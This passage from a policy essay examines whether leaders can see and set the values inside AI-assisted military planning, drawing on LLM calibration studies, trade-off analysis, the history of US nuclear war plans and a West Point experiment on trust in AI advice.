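Describing a person worked less well than naming a value. When models in the same study were told to answer opinion polls as members of a demographic group would, their average accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. For people with high incomes, one model's accuracy fell from 70% to 56.4%. These results are a reason to doubt that an instruction such as "decide as the minister would" would work, although a minister's recorded decisions might give a model more information than an income bracket does.

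These tests check only whether a model moves toward "high" or "low". A government that wants a model to weigh delay against deaths also needs to know how far the model moves.

### Whether a stated ratio takes hold

Yamin and colleagues measured this in medical triage. They used 1,248 versions of patient cases and asked each model two separate questions: how likely the patient was to need emergency care, and whether to send the patient to an emergency department. Comparing the answers revealed the probability at which each model switched to "yes". If *p* is that switching probability, the model is acting as if a missed emergency were (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A model that switches at one in eleven is using a ratio of ten. (The threshold for striking a suspected military compound works in the same way.)

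When no priority was stated, the ratio varied between models, and within the same model it varied with how much reasoning was allowed before an answer. Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek models did too when they could reason first. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

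A model that responds too weakly to its instructions could strike sites it should spare. Suppose a minister says that a wrong strike is 100 times as bad as a missed target. The model should then strike only if the probability that the target is military is above 0.99. If it acts as if the ratio were 20, it will strike at anything above 0.95, including a site rated at 0.97, against the minister's instructions. An officer reading the prompt would not see the error, because the prompt gives the correct ratio.

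### The same preference, asked another way

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give good reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it weighs competing considerations. They described a customer's preferences to six models, then asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions were about the most the customer would pay for one item, and others were about the price change that would make two offers equally attractive.

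A model's separate valuations of two options should agree with its direct comparison of them. If a customer would pay $500 for one flight and $350 for another, the customer should be indifferent between them when the first costs $150 more. The models' answers showed large inconsistencies of this kind, and repeating the questions does not remove them, because averaging cancels only random variation. If military staff asked a model how many lives each of two bases was worth, the difference between its answers might therefore not match its direct comparison of the bases.

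A model's stated attitudes can also conflict with its choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to bet on one of the two and both had equal track records, they more often chose the algorithm. A model's claim that it has adopted the minister's priorities is therefore weak evidence that it has.

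Even trivial changes in format can change a model's answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers on opinion surveys, or asked for a number instead of words, the shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in how people answered. Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability, but they measured how models rank very different outcomes, which is easier to keep constant than an answer on a four-point scale. Choosing between two plausible courses of action may be closer to answering a survey, since a military staff has usually discarded the obviously bad plans already.

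### Testing an instruction before using it

A defense ministry could combine these methods to test an instruction. It would state a rate, such as 20 civilian deaths per percentage point in the chance of success, regardless of the victims' nationality, and run a choice experiment with that instruction in the prompt. It would repeat the experiment with the plans in the opposite order, with different wording and with different countries. It would also have to change the stated rate, because a model that would use a rate of 20 without being told to would pass the first test even if the instruction had no effect.

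The results might look like this:

| Deaths accepted per point of success (invented results) | Told 5 | Told 20 | Told 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 7 | 20 | 65 |
| Plans in the opposite order | 7 | 21 | 63 |
| "Lives lost" changed to "lives saved" | 10 | 31 | 98 |
| Different enemy country | 16 | 48 | 150 |

This model responds to the instruction, but less than proportionally: a twentyfold change in the stated rate changes its behavior about ninefold. Order barely affects it. The most serious problem, shown in the bottom row, is that changing the enemy's name more than doubles the deaths the model accepts. A ministry that tested only the original wording at a rate of 20 would have seen a perfect result.

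The test would need repeating after each model update, and it would cover only the values in the instruction. If the minister mentions deaths and success but not allies or time, the model's training still determines how much allied support and delay count. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and its choices fitted a curve that discounts steeply over short delays and less steeply after that. An officer whose instruction doesn't mention the future may get recommendations that discount it in a similar way.

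### Keeping the ratio outside the model

Yamin and colleagues suggest having the model supply only a probability, which ordinary software then compares with a threshold based on the ratio that people have chosen. The model then doesn't have to apply the ratio itself. This is close to the division of labor Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. An official can read and change the threshold. Rewording a request can't alter the threshold, although it could still alter the probability.

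This works only if the probabilities are good enough. Most of the models in the triage study ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated, so when they stated 80%, they were not right 80% of the time. Yamin and colleagues would correct for this by choosing the threshold that gives the best results on a modest sample of cases that local experts have reviewed. A hospital can collect such a sample fairly easily. A targeting staff might be able to collect one for identifying buildings, if someone checks afterwards what the buildings were. There are far too few cases to set a threshold this way for the chance that a strike will start a wider war.

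## Whether showing trade-offs returns the choice to leaders

Even when a weight is set outside the language model, where officials can change it, somebody still has to choose it, and few ministers could say how many points a plan should lose for each civilian death. Under one proposal, the software works out which plan ranks first at each possible weight, and a minister only has to say which range of weights seems right.

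### Where the recommendation changes

In the strait example, the recommendation switches from plan A (strikes on the mainland) to plan B (armed escort) when the penalty for each civilian death reaches about 0.185 points, and to plan C (blockade and talks) when it reaches 0.75.

Points mean little outside the planning staff, but each percentage point of success is worth 10 points, so the staff can ask the minister how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. An answer above 54 favors the strikes, and one below about 13 favors the talks. A minister who says "perhaps 20 or 30" has chosen the escort without settling on a number.

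Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption or weight to see whether the recommended plan changes. It can vary two weights at once. This table adds a penalty for a wider war, multiplied by the probability of that war under each plan.

| Points per civilian death | A leads if a wider war costs | B leads if it costs | C leads if it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 3,571 | 3,571 to 3,750 | over 3,750 |
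| 0.10 | under 1,643 | 1,643 to 3,250 | over 3,250 |
| 0.25 | never | under 2,500 | over 2,500 |
| 0.50 | never | under 1,250 | over 1,250 |

At 0.25 points per civilian death, 2,500 points is the penalty for 10,000 civilian deaths. Many ministers would regard a wider war as worse than that, so they would prefer the talks, although the formula without a charge for war recommends the escort. They don't need to decide how much worse. (The table compares average outcomes. A rule that looked at the worst cases would move the switching points.)

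### A plan that no weights select

A list of the plans that win under each possible weighting can still leave out a reasonable plan. The following example compares plans only on success and civilian deaths, and adds a plan D, a smaller set of strikes with a 0.80 chance of success and 700 civilian deaths.

| Plan (invented) | Chance of success | Civilian deaths | Score if each death costs *c* points |
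|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,500 | 900 − 1,500*c* |
| D | 0.80 | 700 | 800 − 700*c* |
| B | 0.75 | 150 | 750 − 150*c* |
| C | 0.50 | 50 | 500 − 50*c* |

D belongs on the trade-off frontier because no other plan is at least as good on both measures. But no value of *c* makes D better than both A and B, since D beats A only if *c* is above 0.125 and beats B only if *c* is below about 0.091.

The reason is that a weighted sum compares D with mixtures of the other plans. A one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of B would give the same 0.80 chance of success as D, with an average of 600 deaths, 100 fewer than D. The formula therefore ranks this random choice above D, even though it would leave the decision to bomb the mainland to chance. A minister who finds A's 1,500 deaths intolerable and B's 0.75 chance of success too low could reasonably prefer D.

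Other methods do find it. The staff could ask for the most successful plan that kills no more than a given number of civilians, then keep raising the limit:

- 50 to 149 deaths gives C.
- 150 to 699 gives B.
- 700 to 1,499 gives D.
- 1,500 or more gives A.

A formula in which each additional death counts for more than the last can also select D. If the penalty is 0.0001 points times the square of the number of deaths, D scores 751, B about 748 and A 675. Akay and colleagues note that weighted sums have this weakness and that nonlinear formulas can overcome it.

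### Before the search or after it

Akay and colleagues also describe three points at which people can state their preferences. People can set the weights before the software searches for plans, choose among the results afterwards, or go back and forth with the software until they settle on a plan.

Their example shows what choosing afterwards could add. The ranking of its two scenarios depended on how the software calculated the weights. One scenario averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while the other averaged 8 and 10. The first scenario therefore ranks higher whenever force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight. Deciding whether force protection deserves more or less than that would be much easier for a commander than deciding which statistical formula should calculate the weight.

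Researchers have made a similar case in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Engineers usually combine everything they want into one reward, watch what the program does, and adjust the reward until they find the behavior acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this gives engineers decisions that belong to others, such as a government managing a reservoir. The engineers have to guess what the government wants and how changing the reward will alter the program's behavior. They may also stop at the first acceptable result. In one case, researchers trained a clutch controller with a single reward and got acceptable performance, but a later team tried several formulas for the reward and found better controllers.

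Hayes and colleagues would keep the objectives separate and train a set of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that make different trade-offs. Keeping the objectives separate also makes the program's choices easier to question. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner might learn from a single score only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451 points. With separate scores, the owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point, and can then dispute either that estimate or the importance given to the dog. If a government's priorities change, it can switch to another policy without retraining the program.

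Stating preferences first still has advantages. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that when the weights are known in advance, the method produces a single policy, so nobody has to choose among several. That suits a missile defense battery with seconds to act. But *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes cases in which nobody ever knows the user's preferences explicitly, and Cibulski's *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (2024) treats preferences as something people form gradually while choosing. If that is true of ministers, weights they write down before seeing any plans are partly guesses about what they will later want.

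*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a civilian tool that combines the two approaches for officials who have to balance infections against economic losses. The software finds the best policy for each of several weights, simulates the likely range of infections and losses, and lets the officials compare the results. This is practical because they choose among only a few actions at a time. But a military tool that generated its options by trying different weights in a weighted sum would never show a minister plan D.

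### Kent's curves of cost against survivors

The Pentagon tried something like this in 1964, when Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led a study of how the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. The January version, Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), presents its results as 29 graphs so that readers can see what happens on either side of each optimum. The table below gives its estimates for an attack on American cities by 400 missiles. The last column divides each increase in spending by the additional survivors, in a population of 210 million.

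| Spending on shelters and defenses | Population surviving | Cost per additional survivor |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | – |
| $5.8 billion | 52% | about $130 |
| $15.1 billion | 58% | about $740 |
| $23.2 billion | 62% | about $960 |
| $35.9 billion | 66% | about $1,500 |

The first $5.8 billion, for fallout shelters, does by far the most good. After that, the last column shows roughly the cost per life saved that a leader would have to accept to move to the next level of spending. These figures are very low because they assume that the attack happens. If the chance of attack were 1%, each expected life saved would cost 100 times as much, or about $150,000 in the bottom row. The graphs do not give a probability of war, so anyone using them to set a budget has to supply one.

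The study ends by dividing the work between leaders and analysts. It says that the "final decision as to the total budget is a matter of judgment", but that splitting that budget among programs is a technical problem.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, used the results of the fuller study to reject the aim itself. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls that keeping 70% of the population alive would have cost $28 billion. McNamara observed that critics would point to the 60 million or more who would still die. The Soviet Union could also undo the effort more cheaply by building more missiles. McNamara suggested negotiating limits on defenses instead, and damage limitation disappeared from that year's statement of strategic objectives. Kent had an interest in the study's reputation and wrote more than four decades later, but his account is still good evidence for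 the proposal, because a program told to find the cheapest way to save 70% could not have recommended a treaty.

The supposedly technical part also contained a value judgment. Kent's team left blast shelters out of the final comparison, although at higher levels of spending shelters saved at least as many lives per dollar as missile defense. The team excluded them because they protected only people, while missile defense also protected factories. This was sensible if the two options saved the same number of people, but if shelters saved more, a leader who cared mainly about lives might have wanted them. The civil defense contractors who had studied the shelters kept objecting after the team dropped them from the comparison.

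### When the forecasts are in doubt

A frontier is only as accurate as its forecasts. Kent admits that the published version of the study understated the cost of damage limitation relative to Soviet missiles because it used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate. It put the American cost of 70% survival at 0.8 times the Soviet cost, but the corrected figure was about 2. McNamara's briefing used the corrected figures.

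The closest recent military work has the same problem. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) uses a research model, not a tool in service, to plot how well a defense against a swarm would perform with 1 to 70 defenders. The paper warns that a poor model of losses can distort the whole curve and make commanders too optimistic about how few defenders they need. Every point on such a curve can be wrong in the same direction, so comparing the points won't reveal the error.

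Analysts can respond by testing plans against several forecasts. Kent describes another case from the 1960s, when American planners assigned 200 nuclear warheads to 40 suspected antimissile sites near Tallinn, five for each site. Analysts in the defense secretary's office called this "ridiculous". Intelligence put the chance that an interceptor would stop a warhead somewhere between 20% and 80%. Kent assumed a total attack of 1,000 warheads and calculated how many would get past the defenses to other targets if the chance was 80%. The 20% column below applies his method to the more optimistic figure.

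| Warheads per site | Reach other targets (20% chance of interception) | Reach other targets (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 602 |
| 2 | 916 | 654 |
| 4 | 840 | 696 |
| 5 | 800 | 694 |

Kent defended five per site as about right, arguing that planners should prepare for the worst case. Four is slightly better than five even in the worst case, and clearly better if the defenses are weak. But the choice among one, two and four depends on the planner's attitude to risk as well as on arithmetic. A planner who thought the two forecasts equally likely and cared only about the average outcome would choose two.

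Robust decision making, a method RAND has promoted for defense planning, does this on a much larger scale. Analysts test each plan against a wide range of plausible futures and identify those in which it fails to meet its goals. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that aircraft carry, in what RAND calls a proof of concept. This work addressed a gap identified by Loeb (2005), who found that planners buying precision munitions could not readily see how cost traded off against effectiveness across different wars. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) later highlighted the method for use in designing future forces.

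This helps leaders who distrust a single forecast, but they still have to say what counts as failure. If the goal at Tallinn was to get 650 warheads through, two per site would succeed under both forecasts. If the goal was 690, only four or five per site would. An analyst who sets the goal without asking leaders can decide which plan looks robust. RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* suggests a partial remedy: let officials see what a plan's summary rating is based on and change the assumptions.

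### What a display leaves out

Software that draws a frontier first removes every plan that another plan beats on all the measures it counts. Suppose the staff had proposed an escort run jointly with neutral navies, with a 0.74 chance of success and 160 civilian deaths. Plan B is slightly better on both measures, so the minister would never see the joint escort, even if it was the only plan that kept the neutral countries friendly. One solution is to list the plans that narrowly missed the frontier, along with anything unusual about them. This list would need to be separate from the frontier, because people tend to like an option more when they see it beside a slightly worse version.

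Adding more measures keeps such plans but creates a different problem. If 1,000 plans scored at random on each measure, independently of the others, this is how many would be on the frontier on average:

| Measures compared | Plans left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 6 | 270 |

The strait example has four measures, without counting the effects on allies or the situation after two years. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis with about 17 objectives for buying a single tank. No minister will look through hundreds of plans, and 17 dimensions cannot be drawn on a graph, so the staff will have to combine measures or pick a few plans. Both require judgments about what matters. Quade and Boucher's 1968 book on systems analysis opens with Henry Kissinger's related complaint that an "already overworked leadership group" could not absorb the intricacy of technical studies.

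A slider's starting value and range may matter too. Suppose the minister can set the weight on a civilian death with a slider that starts at 0.25 and runs from 0 to 0.5. The talks rank first only above 0.75, so the minister will see only the strikes or the escort ranked first. The weight on a wider war is also fixed at zero, unless someone has added a second slider. A better display would show every value at which the top option changes before asking the minister to set one, and it would list the weights that the minister cannot change.

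### Experiments with trade-off displays

For *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues tested such displays in 2019 on 142 people, whose average age was about 22, in a university laboratory. The participants chose how much waste a factory should release into a lake over 100 years. More waste brought more income but made the water dirtier and raised the chance of lasting ecological damage. Half the participants had sliders that changed the diagram, and the other half had six fixed pictures of sample strategies. Some saw the problem described in terms of a lake, while others saw it labeled only with letters.

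Each score below is the share of randomly generated strategies that were farther from the frontier than the participant's choice. Random choices would therefore average 0.50.

| Task | With sliders | With fixed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One aim, two controls | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| One aim, three controls | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Two aims, two controls | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Three aims, two controls | 0.43 | 0.57 |

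With three aims, the people using sliders did slightly worse than chance. Oprean and colleagues conclude that trade-off diagrams alone are enough for problems with few aims but stop helping as problems become more complex. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for military planning, because the participants had to find the frontier themselves. A planning program could find it for leaders, who would then only have to choose among the plans on it.

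When there were two aims, people with sliders favored clean water more often than people with fixed pictures, whose choices varied more. The sliders may have helped people find the point at which the lake suddenly deteriorated, or the people with pictures may have copied the examples. Either way, the form of the display affected which trade-off people made, although everyone faced the same lake.

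*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* compared several types of chart and found signs that people take only a limited number of dimensions into account. People who often used charts did better, so training might help. Cibulski warns that many display tools are based on simplified decision tasks and may not work as well in real ones.

Neither experiment involved political leaders or a military plan. Everyone in the lake experiment saw trade-off diagrams, so it cannot show whether the diagrams work better than a single recommendation. Researchers could test that in a crisis exercise with former ministers and senior officials. Each person would first answer questions about how many deaths or how much delay they would accept. One group would then get a ranked list of plans, and another would get the same plans with their switching points. Suppose people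 with the ranked list mostly took the top plan whatever they had answered, while those with switching points chose plans that matched their answers. The switching points would then have given people a choice that the ranked list had not.

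## Whether leaders examine and change the values in their plans

Showing leaders a trade-off achieves little unless they use their authority to change the plan. US nuclear war planning is the best-documented test of whether they do, because historians can now compare what several presidents asked for with what the planners produced. The planners had no AI, but they turned political aims into lists of targets, much as planning software does now.

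### The first integrated nuclear plan

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, combined the nuclear forces of all the US services and commands in one attack. A staff at Strategic Air Command wrote it in 1960, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Kennedy on it in September 1961, in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*. The planners had cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered these with about 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and allied states. Given enough warning, US forces would launch 3,267 weapons.

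Some of the plan's most important value judgments looked like technical standards. One was the required chance of destroying each target. Kaplan, in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, reports that the staff set it at 80% for 715 targets, 90% for 592, 95% for 213 and 97% for seven. If one weapon has a chance *p* of destroying a target, *n* independent weapons have a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

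If *p* is 0.6 (an invented figure), an 80% standard requires two weapons and a 95% standard requires four. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75% chance of getting a weapon to each target. The finished plan averaged 85%, according to declassified histories published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007).

The planners also defined damage as destruction by blast, leaving out fire and radiation. By their criteria, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records. A 22-kiloton bomb devastated Nagasaki in 1945.

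The plan also had no built-in option to spare China. Its 14 options differed only in how long the forces had to prepare, and so in how many weapons they could launch. It was designed to let a president withhold most strikes on the Soviet satellite states. The Joint Chiefs said that a president could also order the forces to spare other targets, but warned that this carried "grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives an estimate of 104 million deaths in China, which might not have been in the war.

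General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to this at a briefing in December 1960. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who was there, described the scene decades later. Someone asked what would happen if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would spoil the plan. Shoup replied that a plan that killed 300 million Chinese when it might not be their war was not a good plan. Rubel's figure is much higher than the declassified estimate, but Shoup's objection doesn't depend on the number. He could make it without seeing the calculations.

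### What Kennedy's officials changed

By Kaplan's account, McNamara heard about the plan within days of becoming defense secretary and was appalled. During the Berlin crisis that September, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen, an economist who had been in the job for only about a month according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), went further and proposed an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes his plan for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. This plan was not necessarily safer, since a president might have been tempted to order a first strike that promised to kill far fewer people.

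McNamara pressed for more choice, and the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance. The staff took eight months to turn it into SIOP-63, which had five main options, some of which avoided cities. The strategist Desmond Ball writes that the new plan also separated China from the Soviet Union for targeting, which met Shoup's objection. In July 1962 McNamara asked for tables of the weapons, expected damage and casualties under each option, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

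Burr reports that the new plan allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. The high damage standards remained, however. The guidance called for a 90% chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. A large number of options is therefore poor evidence that leaders have changed the values behind a plan.

### The review of 1989–1991

Carter and Reagan later tried to change the plans too, issuing guidance on sparing cities and on limited strikes. Burr (2020) writes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that planners in Nebraska worked without reference to this guidance and with little civilian scrutiny. Under official policy, the United States was supposed to be able to absorb the first wave of an attack before responding. But General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, said planners built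 a system that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived (quoted in Blair, 2014).

Kaplan describes a 1989 briefing on the current nuclear war plan for Dick Cheney, the new defense secretary. The plan aimed 725 nuclear weapons at the Soviet transport network, and the general giving the briefing couldn't explain why. Cheney sent Franklin Miller, a civilian analyst, to Omaha with authority to see everything.

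Miller found 69 warheads aimed at one missile defense site near Moscow that had 68 interceptors. The planners had assumed that each interceptor would probably stop a warhead, and they wanted to be certain that one got through. To destroy the Soviet tank army, they had targeted the tanks, the tank factory, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine.

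The most important discovery came when one of Miller's assistants asked a planning officer whether the cuts in a proposed arms control treaty would leave enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union. The officer replied that his staff did no such analysis and was not allowed to. The staff aimed all the weapons it had at all the targets on the list. Nobody was responsible for working out how many weapons the leaders' aims required, though leaders could assume that experts had done so.

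Miller's team and officers from the Joint Chiefs then checked every weapon against every target. They calculated that 5,888 weapons, instead of roughly 12,000, could meet the existing aims. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported in 1991 that the review had removed well over 1,000 of about 8,500 targets and relaxed some damage standards. About 1,000 of those targets were in Eastern Europe, whose governments were no longer enemies.

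Accounts differ on who deserves credit. Kaplan calls this the first real scrutiny of the plan by anyone from Washington. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011) describes earlier reforms, between 1985 and 1988, and the Los Angeles Times says military leaders asked for the later review. Miller probably built on the earlier reforms, and it must have helped that many officers agreed with him.

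### Access, time and authority

President Obama ordered a similar review in 2010. General Robert Kehler, who led the nuclear forces, told officials that a 90% chance of destroying a certain target would require two warheads and a 75% chance would require one. He let them choose between the two. This is close to an ideal division of labor, since the expert showed when a second warhead would be needed and the political officials made the value judgment.

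| Review | Access | Time | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Briefings, then tables on each option | Eight months to write the new plan | Defense secretary, working through the Joint Chiefs | More options, with high damage standards |
| 1989–91 | Every weapon and target | About two years | Defense secretary, with the Joint Chiefs' support | Same aims with about half the weapons |
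| Begun in 2010 | Every weapon and target, with the commander in the room | Regular meetings for four months | President | A third of the weapons judged unnecessary, but no cut |

Obama's officials concluded that the United States could safely go from 1,550 deployed weapons to 1,000. The Joint Chiefs would endorse this publicly only if Russia made the same cut, and Obama expected no support in Congress for a unilateral cut. He understood the choice and kept the number at 1,550.

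Outsiders have had much less access than these officials. Auditors from GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in 1991 that they had not seen the policy documents war planners used, so they couldn't fully verify how the planners turned policy into targeting options. The planners also recovered some of their influence. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) argues that Strategic Command's own analysis and lobbying helped limit the disarmament ambitions of a 1994 review.

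### Three options for Afghanistan

Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan shows that a leader with time and authority can still have few real choices. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), General Stanley McChrystal offered options with roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000 more troops. The largest was unrealistic because the armed forces didn't have that many troops available, and the smallest mostly provided trainers. Obama complained that he really had only one option.

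Vice President Biden wanted a narrower mission aimed at al-Qaeda, and General James Cartwright, the second-ranking US officer, helped develop a version with about 20,000 troops. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted presenting it, according to Woodward. The officers may have sincerely predicted that a smaller force would fail, but Obama had trouble judging that prediction because the staff had put much more work into the plan they preferred.

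After about three months of meetings, Obama sent 30,000 troops and announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. He also dictated written terms that ruled out a fully resourced counterinsurgency. He changed the time horizon and the stated aim, although the number of troops stayed close to the military's preferred option.

### Cadets and a mistaken algorithm

Another worry with AI is that people will accept its recommendations without questioning them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was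 correct and how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. These results are for the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
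| Did not switch when the advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They had also done better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

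Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a sign of undue distrust of algorithms. That row is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

The experiment counts against the idea that military people simply do what software recommends, but it is only weak evidence about how senior leaders choose a campaign plan. The cadets could see that the advice was wrong by comparing each aircraft with a guide, while a minister has no guide that gives the correct weight for a civilian death. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system did not alert them, such as when a minister overlooks the risk of a wider war because the formula left it out. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with mid-career and senior officers. It would help to include some recommendations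 that are factually correct but rest on a value the officers would reject.

### Reviews that take longer than the war

The US campaign against Iran made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A four-month review like Obama's would have taken three times as long as the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry cite an even faster rate, 5,000 targets in a day, from a book on Project Maven. An official who spent one minute on each target would need 83 hours to review them all.

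Faster targeting also needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that took a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer people who might challenge a plan's values as Shoup did, although most of those 2,000 would never have done so.

Leaders can still review the settings that apply to every target. A minister could examine the penalty setting for a civilian death in an afternoon, before any war, and the decision would affect all 5,000 targets. Language models are harder to review. Under the Pentagon's 30-day deployment rule, a four-month study of one model's priorities might describe a model the forces no longer use.

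### A procedure and how it would have worked

A workable review could have five steps:

1. The planning staff list every value setting in the plan, including harms that carry no penalty.
2. A named official approves each important setting.
3. The staff rerun the plan under different settings and report when the recommendation changes.
4. A separate team writes a rival plan built on another aim.
5. Each approval expires when the policy behind it changes.

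For the invented plan to reopen a strait, part of the list might look like this:

| Setting | Value in the plan | Who approves it | When approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each civilian death | 0.25 points | Defense minister | The government changes its casualty rules |
| Penalty for a wider war | None | Head of government | Another state enters the crisis |
| Time horizon | 30 days | Head of government | The war aim changes |
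| Maximum age of intelligence for a strike | 90 days | Military commander | A strike hits a site that has changed use |

A plan may have hundreds of settings, and leaders shouldn't see them all. The reruns can identify the few that change which plan ranks first, so that leaders review only those. Armed forces already do something similar when they refer a strike to a higher authority because its expected casualties exceed a set level.

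The list and signatures would have achieved only part of this in 1960, because Eisenhower had approved both the mix of military and city targets and the 75% minimum. The list would need to record both the 75% he approved and the 85% planners reached. In 1989 the list would have had a blank where somebody should have decided how many weapons were enough, and that blank might have prompted someone to ask Cheney's question years earlier.

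In 1961, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that they had no effective way to rapidly rework SIOP-62, the US nuclear war plan, once he had ordered its execution. Software can now rework a plan in minutes, a real advantage of automated planning. But changing the damage standards in SIOP-62 would not have revealed the problem with China unless someone had thought to include a setting for sparing China.

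A rival plan exposes such assumptions better than reruns of the original plan do. Kaysen started from a crisis over Berlin and planned a very different attack. In 2009, rerunning McChrystal's plan with more or fewer troops would have produced much the same options that Obama complained about, while a fully developed version of Biden's mission would have given him a second aim to consider. The rival team needs the same data as the main staff and enough time, or leaders will be comparing a finished plan with a rough one. Its work would also give a minister better questions to ask in what Eliot Cohen called the unequal dialogue.

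An expiry rule would have mattered most for SIOP-62. Eisenhower's defense secretary approved the plan in December 1960, and it took effect in April 1961, when Kennedy was already president. The rule would have required the new administration to approve the settings or change them. Approval might lapse during a crisis and leave the forces without a plan, so the old settings could stay in use for a fixed period, clearly labeled as not approved by the current government.

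All five steps depend on planners honestly reporting what they have done. Carter and Reagan had given written guidance, but checking the plan against it required someone with Miller's access. The procedure therefore also needs an inspector who can examine any part of a plan without asking the planners' permission.

### What current rules require

The closest US rule dates from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. It requires the defense secretary to give the military written policy guidance for preparing and reviewing contingency plans. The under secretary for policy, a senior civilian, helps with the review. The rule supports the general idea of civilian approval, but Miller found the problems in Omaha three years after the act passed, so written guidance was not enough.

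Newer rules mostly concern reliability and human control:

- National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 2026, calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to ensure this and directs no money to it.
- The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review some systems before the forces use them. It is about weapons, so it does not reach software that only recommends a plan.
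- An international political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that reduces excessive trust in AI. It is not legally binding.

None of these rules requires a list of value settings, a rival plan or expiry. The Pentagon's AI strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, so a procedure set only by internal regulations might not last.

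Expert advice has a similar gap. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest that commanders ask whether a system has a clear scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how operators understand its outputs. These are good questions, especially since few models of whole campaigns have been adequately validated. But a system could pass on all three and still use a weight that no leader had chosen.

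### Leaks, commitments and votes

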